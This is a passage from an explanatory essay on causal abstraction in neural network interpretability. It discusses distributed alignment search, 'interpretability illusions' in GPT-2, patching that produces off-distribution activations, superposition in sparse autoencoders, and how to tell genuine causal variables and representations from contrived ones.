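| Both h1 and h2 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Only the sum h1 + h2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| h3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |

Patching the sum works as well as patching h3. The patch takes information about the source from h1, which has no effect on the output, and writes it into h2, which normally carries no information. Replacing both h1 and h2 copies more of the source, but the effect disappears.

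Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small when the task was to identify who receives something. Each text introduces two people and repeats the name of the one who gives, so the model should continue with the other name. Wang and colleagues had shown in 2023 that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The neurons in layer 8 contributed very little. Their 3,072 activations are mapped to an output vector of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activation space are disconnected.

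The team used DAS to look for a single direction that encodes the order of the names, both among the layer's neurons and in the residual stream, the running total that every part of the model adds to and later parts read from. The table shows the average fall in the model's preference for the right name (100 per cent would remove it) and the share of answers that flipped to the wrong name.

| What the patch replaces | Fall in preference | Flipped answers |
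|---|---|---|
| Direction found among the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the layer's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Every direction in the residual stream is connected to something downstream, so for that test they removed the part of the direction that the three main name-picking heads do not read. All three patches to the residual stream had a strong effect. When they patched the neurons, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and replacing all the neurons' activations slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name.

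As a control, the team replaced the layer's weights with random numbers. They could still find a direction among the neurons, and it had an even stronger effect. They expect such directions in any layer of neurons between two parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream.

In the larger GPT2-XL, Makelov and colleagues patched activations from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" to make the model answer "Rome". Patching along a direction in the neurons' activations often worked, but not after they removed the direction's disconnected part. This may explain why ROME edits work even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored, as Hase and colleagues found in 2023. ROME changes a fact in a language model by slightly changing one layer's weights. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit does nearly the same thing as an edit along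 one direction, which also stops working without its disconnected part. An edit can make the model answer "Rome" through a pathway it doesn't normally use, so its success doesn't show that the model stored "Paris" in that layer.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these directions an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that the directions exist but reject the label. In the three-unit network, 2·h2 is the same as the sum h1 + h2 minus the difference h1 − h2, so we can rewrite the output as:

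y = (h1 + h2) − (h1 − h2) + h3

On every input x, the network computes x − x + x, with all three terms equal in size. Under this description, the sum carries the input to the output just as h3 does, and the difference cancels the sum. Makelov and colleagues concede the same about their example. As with circuit M*, which parts look idle depends on the variables we use to describe the network.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. When they remove the disconnected part of h3, they are left with the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full effect. But patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and this one is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 raises the output to 5, so h3 passes the test. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this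 example it removes the loss entirely.

The reply's conclusion still holds despite this mistake, because the diagonal direction now passes the test too. The network has only one output, so removing the disconnected part of any direction that affects that output leaves the same line, and the test cannot distinguish h3 from the diagonal. In GPT-2 the neurons write to 768 dimensions, so removing the disconnected parts of different directions can leave different lines.

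On GPT-2, the two teams' measurements agree closely. Wu and colleagues looked for the order of the names and got an IIA of about 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8, but only 4 per cent in the layer's neurons, which they read as a failure to find anything there. They also object to measuring falls in preference, because a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as about 50 per cent without changing any answer. That is a fair warning about the measure, but GPT-2 starts with a preference of about 33 to 1. A fall of 46.7 per cent reduces it to roughly 6 to 1, and Makelov and colleagues point out that three such components together would reverse the answer.

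The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. Wu and colleagues note that such a direction is consistent with a trivial algorithm that just returns the source's answer, and that it would probably not work for other facts.

The remaining problem is where the variable is located. Neither team thinks GPT-2 gets the order of the names from layer 8's neurons, yet a search guided only by the output found a direction there with a real effect. Wu and colleagues are right that this is a fact about the network's geometry. But if we can find such a direction even with random weights, finding one is no evidence that training put the variable there. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream and checking the result by means other than its effect on the output.

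### States the network never reaches

Patching the diagonal set h2 to 2, a value it never has on any input. This cannot be the whole objection to that patch, because patching h3 also gives a state, (1, 0, 5), that no input produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such states are a normal result of patching. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. The paper proves that with enough patches this happens for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

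They also found that three common methods moved language models' activations away from the natural ones by more than natural samples differ from one another. The methods were adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS with a learned number of dimensions.

In their account, a shift is harmless if later computation ignores it, but whether it is harmless depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. Both successful patches in the three-unit network give the same output as the natural state (5, 0, 5). If we claim only that the hidden layer as a whole passes 5 to the output, neither shift matters. But if we claim to have found the unit that normally carries the input, the patch on the diagonal misleads us because it works through h2.

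Grant and colleagues call the harmful shifts "pernicious", and illustrate one kind with a small network that assigns an input to class A if at least one of three hidden units is active. Natural inputs of class A activate either the first unit or the second, but never the third. Inputs of class B activate none. To turn B into A, they add the average difference in activations between the two classes to a B input's activations. This changes the decision for both B inputs in the example, but it activates the first unit for one, as a natural A input could, and only the third unit for the other. To someone who saw only the output, the edit would seem to have made the network treat both inputs as ordinary members of A.

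They report that the decision no longer changes if we first move the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, and conclude that the decision changed because the edited state was unnatural. But in both cases the nearest mixture is the midpoint between the two natural A states, and the network does not classify this midpoint as A either. So the check would also reject the edit that worked through the first unit.

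An edit can also have an effect only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a separate context signal can push the decision towards a third class, C. After the edit that activates the silent unit, a signal of 0.8 is enough to change the answer to C, though it would not be enough for a natural input. Testing the edit without the signal would not reveal this problem.

Their correction adds a penalty to the search for the rotation. For each swap, they collect natural activations from inputs on which the algorithm's variables already have the values that the swap should produce. For B1 = 0 and B2 = 1, these are inputs where only the second pair matches. They average these activations, and the penalty grows with the distance between the edited activations and this average. On the price-comparison task that Wu and colleagues had used with Alpaca, a small penalty brought the edited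 activations closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA.

In an artificial task with ten classes, a version restricted to the dimensions assigned to variables reduced the distance between edited and natural activations from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007, while IIA barely changed, from 0.997 to 0.999. It also did better than ordinary DAS when the search used one group of classes and the test used another. Across these runs, differences in distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in how well the result carried over to the test classes.

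Grant and colleagues acknowledge that silent units may still become active when shifts are smaller, and that they have no general method for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones. The example with classes A and B also suggests that an average can be a poor target. If the natural states for one value of a variable fall into separate clusters, the network may not treat their average as having that value.

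### Setting one variable without disturbing another

An edit that sets B1 should also leave B2 and how it affects the answer unchanged. This requirement is called modularity. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, base it on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which changing one mechanism in a system neither changes the others nor gives information about them.

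A causal abstraction does not guarantee modularity. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which the low-level model is a single number from 1 to 4, and the high-level model describes it by two independent binary digits, so that 1 is 00, 2 is 01, 3 is 10 and 4 is 11. Fixing the number always fixes both digits, so setting it to 1 in order to make the last digit 0 also makes the first digit 0, although the high-level model implies that the first digit should keep varying. The high-level model still counts as an abstraction of the low-level one, because the definition they use lets us consider only interventions that set both digits. Beckers and Halpern's stricter notion of strong abstraction excludes this case by requiring a low-level counterpart for every high-level intervention.

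DAS keeps its variables at right angles, but sparse autoencoders usually extract more features than the activation space has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. Suppose two features have directions of length 1 and an inner product of 0.6. If we add one unit of the first, the projection onto the second's direction also increases by 0.6. A later layer that uses this projection to read the second feature will then receive a higher value, even though we meant to change only the first.

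Miller and colleagues prove an upper limit on the damage, under the assumption that activations are weighted sums of feature directions. Averaged over features, the part of this limit that comes from the edit is proportional to

δ²·(d − 1)·μ

where δ is the size of the edit, d is the number of features and μ is the average squared inner product between two different features. Doubling an edit therefore quadruples this part. The factor (d − 1)·μ is the total overlap between an average feature and all the others. It can't be zero when there are more features than dimensions. For the 65,536 features in their main experiment, in an activation space of 2,304 dimensions, a standard result on such sets of vectors puts it at 27 or more. Training can reduce the overlap only down to that level, although few features are active at once.

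In one study, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B with a penalty on overlap, inserted it halfway through the model, and adjusted the rest of the model to work with it. To test whether edits had become more precise, they identified 12 features for men's first names and swapped them for one another in 30 arithmetic word problems, for a total of 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in 62.2 per cent of the answers without the penalty and in 74.9 per cent with the strictest penalty. Arithmetic accuracy was about the same.

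The evidence that the penalty reduced the edits' side effects is weaker. The share of the original wording that survived a swap rose only from 76.3 to 77.3 per cent under the strictest penalty, and it fell to 74.6 and 73.0 per cent under the two milder ones. A measure of how much the other features changed also improved slightly under the strictest penalty and worsened under the milder ones. Because the penalty changed the model itself, the experiment is evidence that developers can make a network more modular, but it doesn't show that an ordinary language model already has variables that we can set separately.

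It can be hard to name the variable that an edit has set. Miller and colleagues, for example, replaced the feature for "Mike" with one whose strongest examples were about aquariums and fish tanks. In a problem about how many pages Mike writes in a year, the model then wrote about "Aquaman" and still reached the correct answer, 624. A researcher who had labelled the feature "aquarium" would have expected fish tanks in the answer, but the feature produced a superhero's name where the man's name had been.

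The arithmetic was also an easy test, as they acknowledge, because the answer doesn't depend on the person's name. A comparable test of B1 would be harder to pass because the edit would have to change a result that the answer depends on, while the network kept using B2 exactly as before.

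## What could separate a real variable from a contrived one?

A variable may still be contrived even if a researcher fixes the map in advance and edits activations carefully, because a flexible enough map can contain the algorithm's answers for every input in the test. Most proposals for excluding such variables either restrict which maps are allowed or require the variable to do more than pass tests on familiar inputs.

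### The case for linear maps

DAS allows only rotations and reflections. The main argument for this restriction is that each layer works with weighted sums, so it can read a linearly stored variable in one step. If extracting a variable takes a ten-layer RevNet, the network would need comparable computation of its own to use it. Geiger and colleagues note that neuroscientists reason similarly about brains. If a linear decoder can recover some information, another brain area can probably use it too. Still, some neuroscientists find linear maps too permissive, and others find them needlessly restrictive.

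The argument shows only that linear storage is convenient, not that it is necessary, because a network with several layers still to run can use a less direct encoding.

The restriction limits how a map separates variables from one another, but a variable can still take up several dimensions, and its values can form any pattern within them. Engels and colleagues showed in 2025 that language models have features that need more than one dimension, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. If Monday is at angle 0 and each day is a seventh of a turn further on, Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal coordinate, 0.62. That coordinate alone can't distinguish them, but two coordinates can, so a rotation that gives the variable two dimensions will capture it. Researchers at Anthropic wrote in 2024 that most interpretability work could adapt to such features with little change, but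 that the field would have to start over if networks did not store information linearly at all.

### A code that no rotation can separate

The small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position in the size of a vector are a real counterexample. Csordás and colleagues described them in 2024 and called the code an "onion". In a simplified version, the symbol a has the vector (1, 0) and b has (0, 1). The network multiplies the first symbol's vector by 1, the second's by 0.1 and the third's by 0.01, then adds the results. The sequence a, b, a becomes (1.01, 0.1), and b, a, a becomes (0.11, 1). We can recover any sequence by repeatedly reading off the largest contribution and subtracting it.

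But no linear map isolates the second symbol. A weighted sum of the two coordinates is independent of the first symbol only if it gives a and b the same weight, and then it is also the same whether the second symbol is a or b. DAS would therefore fail to find a variable for the second symbol, although the network stores that symbol and can repeat it. In the experiments, the smallest networks used only this kind of code, while larger ones also had linear representations.

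Another apparent counterexample came from the choice of variable. In 2023, Li and colleagues reported that a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello stored the state of the board non-linearly. Nanda and colleagues then found a linear code in the same kind of model by describing each square as holding the current player's piece or the opponent's, instead of a black or a white one. Converting between the two descriptions requires an XOR of the square's state and whose turn it is, which no linear map can compute. A researcher who had settled for a flexible map would have missed the simpler variable, which is a good reason to try other variables first when a linear search fails.

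As of August 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear code in a large language model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, an October 2025 paper listed on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, is about the geometry behind a counting task. Curved geometry is not enough for a counterexample, because a curve can lie inside a linear subspace, as the circle of days does. A counterexample would need a variable that no linear subspace isolates, and interventions showing that the model uses it.

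The evidence supports linear maps as a working assumption for large language models, but not as part of the definition of a causal variable. If the definition required linearity, a network that correctly repeats a three-symbol sequence would have no variable for the second symbol.

### Neurons as the network's own axes

A stricter rule would forbid even rotations and accept only neurons or groups of neurons. This rule treats neurons as special because the network applies its non-linear function to each of them separately. If two neurons have the values 1 and −1, ReLU changes them to 1 and 0. If we first turn the axes 45 degrees clockwise, the same point has the coordinates 1.41 and 0. Neither is negative, so ReLU changes nothing, and turning the axes back gives 1 and −1 again. The result therefore depends on the axes, and the network uses the neurons' axes, which researchers call a privileged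 basis.

This fact about the arithmetic doesn't show that single neurons correspond to concepts. In 2023, a team at Anthropic wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". By late 2026, several researchers were arguing the opposite. Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that had supplied much of the early evidence that neurons mix several concepts. Almost no neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. With ordinary improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimated that about 90 per cent of the poles in language models have one main job. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

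Its companion paper tested how few neurons a language model needs at a time. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons on each token and set the others to zero, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. They also found that the many neurons behind a fact generally represent concepts related to it.

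In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain that a neuron is a natural unit for interventions because it adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream on every input. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the residual stream, without training anything. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers, and they steered models about as well as trained methods.

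These results may depend on the text that researchers test. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that a main purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in situations nobody has tried. A neuron could have a different function on unusual text than on ordinary text.

Allowing only neurons as coordinates would rule out many contrived variables. The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof needs coordinates that record the whole input, which single neurons seldom do. Circuit M* would also lack B1, as it does when we allow only rotations.

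But even with a privileged basis, we would not know which neurons to group or how to read them. The rival explanations of the small XOR networks all used plain neurons with thresholds, yet each circuit still had hundreds of readings. The rule would also exclude good candidates, such as B1 and B2, which DAS found in the trained equality network.

The neurons also don't supply axes for the residual stream, where researchers often search for variables. No non-linear function acts on the stream's coordinates one at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, each layer has 14,336 neurons that write into a stream of only 4,096 dimensions. The neurons' output vectors must overlap, so we can't use them as separate coordinates and set each one independently.

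### What a complicated map should cost

We could allow non-linear maps but require a higher score from more complicated ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* lists several precedents for this idea from research on probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained the same probe on the real labels and on random ones. If it learned the random labels almost as well, its success on the real ones showed little about the network. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) recorded the best accuracy at each level of complexity instead of choosing one probe. Voita and Titov (2020) measured how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, so a probe that needs a lot of data or a long description scores worse.

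Arora, Jurafsky and Potts adapted Hewitt and Liang's control to causal abstraction in 2024. An untrained network can serve as a similar control. If we subtract its IIA from that of the trained network, a RevNet that scores 100 per cent on both ends up with a score of zero. The subtraction is a sensible check on the method, but it doesn't show that the trained network lacks the variable, because a RevNet that already scores 100 per cent on the untrained network can't score higher on the trained one.

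It is also unclear how to measure complexity. For the two-unit "and" network, the right map is a rotation, which we can specify with one number, the angle. The proof's map for a layer of two neurons has 240 entries, so by this count it is far more complicated. But all 240 follow the same rule, so a program that can call both the network and the algorithm needs only a few lines to produce them.

A limit on the length of the program would therefore not exclude the map in the proof, unless we also counted the algorithm it uses as part of that length. Counting it seems justified, since the aim is to find out whether the network implements the algorithm. But this would be hard to do for a learned map, because nobody can tell by looking at a RevNet's weights how much of the algorithm they contain.

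Even when researchers agree to prefer simpler maps, their choice of algorithm can depend on which maps they compare. Sutter and colleagues ran such a comparison on the task with three pairs of objects, where P, Q and R record whether each pair matches. This time they trained the networks only to give the right answers, without imposing an algorithm. When the maps were rotations, the algorithm that computes "Q" and "P or R" scored higher than the one that computes "P and Q" and "Q and R", whose score fell towards 0.5 in the later layers.

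With one-layer RevNets, the order was reversed in the second layer. The algorithm with "P and Q" and "Q and R" scored almost perfectly even when the RevNet had only four hidden units, while the other algorithm never reached a perfect score at any size tested. With a ten-layer RevNet, both were almost perfect. Sutter and colleagues hypothesize that the network may first store "P and Q" and "Q and R" in a simple form and later in a non-linear one. If so, a researcher who used only rotations would have picked the wrong algorithm; otherwise, even a small RevNet is complex enough to mislead researchers.

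### When the tests give credit to the wrong input

Simple maps can also be wrong. Suppose a network has two inputs, X1 and X2. A hidden unit X3 copies X1, another hidden unit X4 copies X2, and the output X5 copies X3, so the output depends only on X1. Suppose also that the two inputs are equal in every test, either (0, 0) or (1, 1).

A researcher proposes an algorithm with three variables in a row, each copying the one before it, and assigns them to X2, X3 and X5, in that order. According to this description, X2 causes the output.

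| Run | Network's output | Output the algorithm predicts |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) with X3 set to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) with X3 set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The algorithm passes every intervention test on the hidden variable but fails when the inputs differ. Restricting the map would not help, because this map involves no rotation and each variable is already a single unit with its own value.

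The algorithm agrees with the network whenever the inputs are equal, so one could call it a valid description of those cases. But we usually look inside a network to learn how it gets its answers, and we hope to use that knowledge to predict answers we have not seen. Someone who had correctly identified X1 as the cause would have predicted the output for (1, 0).

A second reply is that no finite test could do better. For any network and any set of tested inputs, we can construct another network that behaves identically on those inputs and differently on a new one. An abstraction valid for the tested inputs will then fail on the new one, so every causal claim needs assumptions about the range of inputs. This is correct, but the puzzle arises without changing the network. The output never depended on X2, so the description was already wrong about the mechanism on (0, 0) and (1, 1).

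A third reply is to accept explanations that hold only for a narrow range of inputs, provided the range is stated. Networks often rely on mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones, and we want to describe those mechanisms. Here, we would state the condition "X1 = X2" with the algorithm. Its predictions are correct under that condition, but the algorithm still has the wrong input as the cause.

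The algorithm is wrong only about the first step, from the inputs to X3. X1 and X2 are equal on every tested input, so the algorithm gives X3 the right value but takes it from the wrong input. Copying X2 alone from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0) would expose the error, since X3 and the output would stay at 0. But that is the same as running the network on (0, 1), which the test excludes. The usual tests don't make such swaps, because they supply the input whole and override only hidden variables.

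The same confusion could affect B1. If the second object were 1 in every test of the equality task, the first pair would match exactly when the first object was 1. B1 and a copy of the first object would then have the same value in every run, and a researcher could not tell them apart with any swap between those runs. The researcher has to think of the rival variables first and then choose inputs on which they differ.

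### Maps that meet new names

A natural requirement is that a variable should keep working on inputs unlike those the researcher used to find it. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a child who judges pairs of shapes and faces correctly. If the child compares the items within each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces, as long as the child can tell "up" from "down". If the child fails, the original test did not show a general ability to compare relations.

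New inputs of the same kind are too easy a test, since Sutter and colleagues' RevNets scored well on them even with untrained networks. In their task of identifying who receives something, the map's training and test sets originally contained different sentences but shared names. In a more relevant test, the two sets shared no names either. The team ran this test on layer 12 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, before and after the model was trained. Even complex maps now failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the RevNet still scored perfectly and a rotation scored reasonably high. In the paper's main text, the team reports only that the learned map fails to generalise, which is true of the untrained model but not the trained one.

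This test separates a model that has learned the task from one that has not, which ordinary IIA could not do. It gives no reason to prefer rotations over RevNets, because both passed on the trained model. The experiment used only one algorithm, so it doesn't show that the test can separate rival algorithms. A map for a rival algorithm might also work with new names if the trained model processes all names in the same way.

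### Predicting when a model will be right

If a variable is part of how a model solves a task, checking it should help predict when the model will fail. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, using five tasks and mainly the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used DAS to find variables on familiar inputs. They then changed details that should not matter, such as the currency of a price or the language of a name, and tried to predict which of the model's answers would be correct.

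Their best method, counterfactual simulation, copies the variable from the new input into runs on familiar inputs that the model gets right. In the task with names, the variable records whether the right name came first or second. If the new input contains unfamiliar names and the right one came first, copying the variable into a familiar run should make the model answer with the first name in that run. If this works across many familiar runs, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new input is correct. If it fails, the model has probably not computed the variable properly. The method needs no examples of wrong answers.

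Huang and colleagues compared it with two simpler methods. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The other is a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The scores in the table are the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Change to the input | Model's accuracy | Model's confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
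|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Different example questions before a factual one | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Distracting text in a multiple-choice test | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings, and its average score was 13.84 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. Its advantage was much less consistent on familiar inputs. On familiar inputs about prices, the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91, but changing the currency reduced the probe's score to 0.63. Many features of the activations predicted correct answers on familiar inputs, but only the few that affected the model's answers still did so on changed inputs.

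The method depends on starting with a good algorithm. In the multiple-choice test, the questions range from international law to abstract algebra and share little except their format. The proposed algorithm therefore describes only a small part of what the model does, and on familiar questions the model's confidence was a slightly better guide than the variable.

Variables with higher IIAs generally predicted errors better, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some variables in early layers passed almost every swap but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. When two candidates for the same variable have similar IIAs, Huang and colleagues recommend preferring the one that predicts errors better.

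This gives us a way to choose between candidate variables that does not come from the definition of causal abstraction. But all the variables in the study came from linear maps, so the experiment compares causal features with features chosen without regard to their causal role. It does not compare natural variables with contrived ones. A RevNet that closely fits a trained model might predict errors just as well. The method also predicts whether an answer is right, and a model can reach the right answer on a strange input through a different mechanism.

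### Variables that shorten the description

Geiger and colleagues suggest why some variables predict behaviour on new inputs and others do not. When people propose an algorithm for a task, they look for one that is short and general. A system that learns from limited examples also does better with such a solution than by memorising each case. They cite evidence that people and neural networks both learn in ways that favour shorter descriptions. Some networks also seem to become able to handle new examples as an algorithm replaces a memorised solution. So if a variable belongs to a short description of the task, training is more likely to have produced something that corresponds to it.

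The equality task can be described briefly as comparing the members of each pair and then comparing the results. That description stays the same length however large the objects are, while a table of answers for four objects has 16 rows if each object is one bit and 65,536 if each is four bits. But which description is shortest depends on the range of inputs. With single bits, the program that counts the 1s is just as short and doesn't use B1. With four-bit objects, that program gives wrong answers, because two different objects, such as 0011 and 0000, can together contain an even number of 1s.

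Circuit M* shows that compressing the behaviour is not enough to separate a real variable from a contrived one. M* and the original algorithm give the same answers on all inputs, so the shortest description of those answers is the same for both. If B1 appears in that description, then by this criterion both systems have B1, including the one whose D1 does nothing. To separate them, we have to consider how each system is built or how it learns.

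### Variables that arise in training

Learning is a clearer test of M*. Gradient descent adjusts the weights leading into a unit according to how the unit affects the error. D1 has no effect on the output, so training on the equality task would not change those weights. If we found a unit like D1 in a trained network, we would need another explanation for it, perhaps an earlier stage of training or another task that required it.

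We could also continue training on a slightly different task, where the first pair counts as matching only when both objects are 1 and the rule for the second pair stays the same. In the original algorithm, only the function for B1 has to change. B2 still records whether the second pair matches, and the last step is the same.

In M*, the output copies D2, so D2 has to change, while D1 can stay as it is. Under the old translation, B2 is 1 when D1 and D2 are equal, but this no longer records whether the second pair matches. On the input (0, 0, 1, 1), D1 is 1 because the first two objects are equal, and D2 is 0 because the correct answer under the new rule is "no". The translation therefore gives B2 = 0, even though the second pair matches and the change in the rule affected only the first pair.

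So the translated variables describe what M* does now, but they are a poor guide to how it would learn. Geiger and colleagues accept that a map between a system and an algorithm is not enough to explain how the system adapts, because the explanation must also take account of how the system learns. Some evidence suggests that further training builds on existing units. In one of their case studies, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of language models before and after additional training and found that the models reused functions their neurons had acquired earlier.

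A definition based on a network's history, however, could treat two identical networks differently. The hand-built equality network passes every test for B1 on binary inputs, and nobody trained it. If someone trained another network and got exactly the same weights, the two would respond identically to every input and every edit, so it would be strange to say that only the trained one has B1. Geiger and colleagues likewise think it useful to keep a notion of implementation that doesn't depend on how a system learned. A definition based on how a network would respond to further training avoids this problem, because that response depends on the present weights and the training procedure, and so would be the same for both networks.

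To use training to pick out variables, we also need to know which parts to follow. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts from the idea that circuits compete during training, so the parts of a circuit survive or disappear together. It concludes that the main difficulty is drawing a circuit's boundaries, because the predictions depend on what we count as a circuit. It proposes working backwards by looking for whatever training selects together. In M*, this would exclude D1, but it would not tell us whether D2 compares the first pair or only contains a table of answers. To find out, we would have to look inside D2 or see which new inputs it gets wrong.

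## When does a causal variable represent something?

Suppose some activations pass every test for B1, including tests on unfamiliar inputs, so that changing them changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. Researchers often also make the stronger claim that the activations represent that the first pair matches. This means the activations are about the two objects and can misrepresent them.

Many causes represent nothing. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of a rifle's firing pin, which passes the trigger's movement on to the cartridge. This causal chain fully explains the shot, so saying that the pin represents the trigger would add nothing. Machine-learning researchers, however, call almost any internal state of a network a representation. *Representation in large language models* objects that the word then no longer makes a useful distinction, because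 it covers every step between input and output.

### Three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, applies a narrower notion from the philosophy of cognitive science to language models. It concerns a pattern of activations, meaning the vectors that one part of a network produces across all the inputs of a task. The pattern represents a property if it meets three conditions:

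- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations for a particular input could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

Geiger and colleagues point out that B2 meets all three conditions in the algorithm for the equality task. We can measure the information as H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about a property Z minus the uncertainty left once we know the activations h. If all sixteen possible binary inputs are equally likely, the second pair matches half the time, so the uncertainty about whether it matches is one bit, and knowing B2 removes all of it. The algorithm also uses this information, since replacing B2 with a coin toss would make the answer right only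 half the time.

B2 can be wrong. On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), both pairs match and the correct answer is "yes". If we hold B2 at 0, it wrongly records a mismatch while B1 stays at 1, and the answer changes to "no". In the hand-built network, we get the same error by holding h3 at 1 while h4 stays at 0, which raises the output from 0 to 0.01.

Other wrong answers occur without misrepresentation. When the hand-built network fails on (300, 0, 1, 0), its states for B1 and B2 both correctly record a mismatch. The mistake arises later, when the network combines the two differences.

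### Testing the conditions in a language model

Suppose we hypothesize that a language model represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Harding's test for the information condition is whether a probe can predict this from the model's activations on new sentences. The hypothesis fails if no suitable probe does much better than guessing.

To test the use condition, a researcher edits the activations to erase information about the subject's grammatical number. Every probe that could plausibly read this information the way later layers do should then be less certain about number, while probes for other properties should give about the same results. If the text so far is "The man with the children", the model might give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. Erasing the information should move both towards 50 per cent if the model uses it, and the condition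 fails if the probabilities don't change.

If an edit meant to remove the subject's number makes the model switch to "was", its performance falls, but losing the number wouldn't explain that switch. The edit has probably damaged other information, such as tense. An unchanged output can also mislead, because one common erasing method removes only what linear probes can detect. A non-linear probe can still recover the property afterwards, and later layers might be able to as well.

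The misrepresentation condition helps explain failures. Harding imagines that BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone blames the error on the model treating "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we edit the activations until suitable probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, leaving everything else unchanged. The model should then give a higher probability to "grammatical". If it doesn't, those activations were not the source of the error.

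An interchange intervention would be a weaker test here. We could copy the activations from another sentence in which "waltzes" is a noun, but we would have to assume that the model had represented that sentence correctly.

Harding's test can also miss an error. Suppose B1 and B2 are both wrongly 0 on the input (1, 1, 1, 1). They are equal, so the output is correctly "yes". If we correct B2 alone, the output becomes wrong. Under the test, a state is a misrepresentation only if correcting it improves the output, so B2 would not count as one.

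*Representation in large language models* objects on related grounds to explaining success by correct representation and failure by misrepresentation. Someone who reads an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways can rely on a map that gets only the highways right. The paper therefore replaces the misrepresentation condition with a test of whether the information enables robust behaviour related to the property, successful or not. These examples are a good reason not to treat better output as the sign of a corrected error, but a weaker reason to drop the condition, because the highway map is still wrong about the other streets even if the driver arrives.

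The paper also objects that Harding ties representation to one task, whereas a map of Toronto helps explain journeys between any two points in the city. The range of tasks affects what we can say B2 represents. Geiger and colleagues suggest that if a child can compare faces but not arrows, the child's counterpart of B2 represents at best sameness within a limited domain.

### Causal role, history and function

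None of these conditions explains where the content comes from. One view is that it comes from causal role. Geiger and colleagues suggest that in the hand-built network, h3 and h4 together represent whether two faces have the same expression, because they play the same causal role in the network as B2 does in the algorithm. This assumes that the inputs already stand for faces and the output for an answer.

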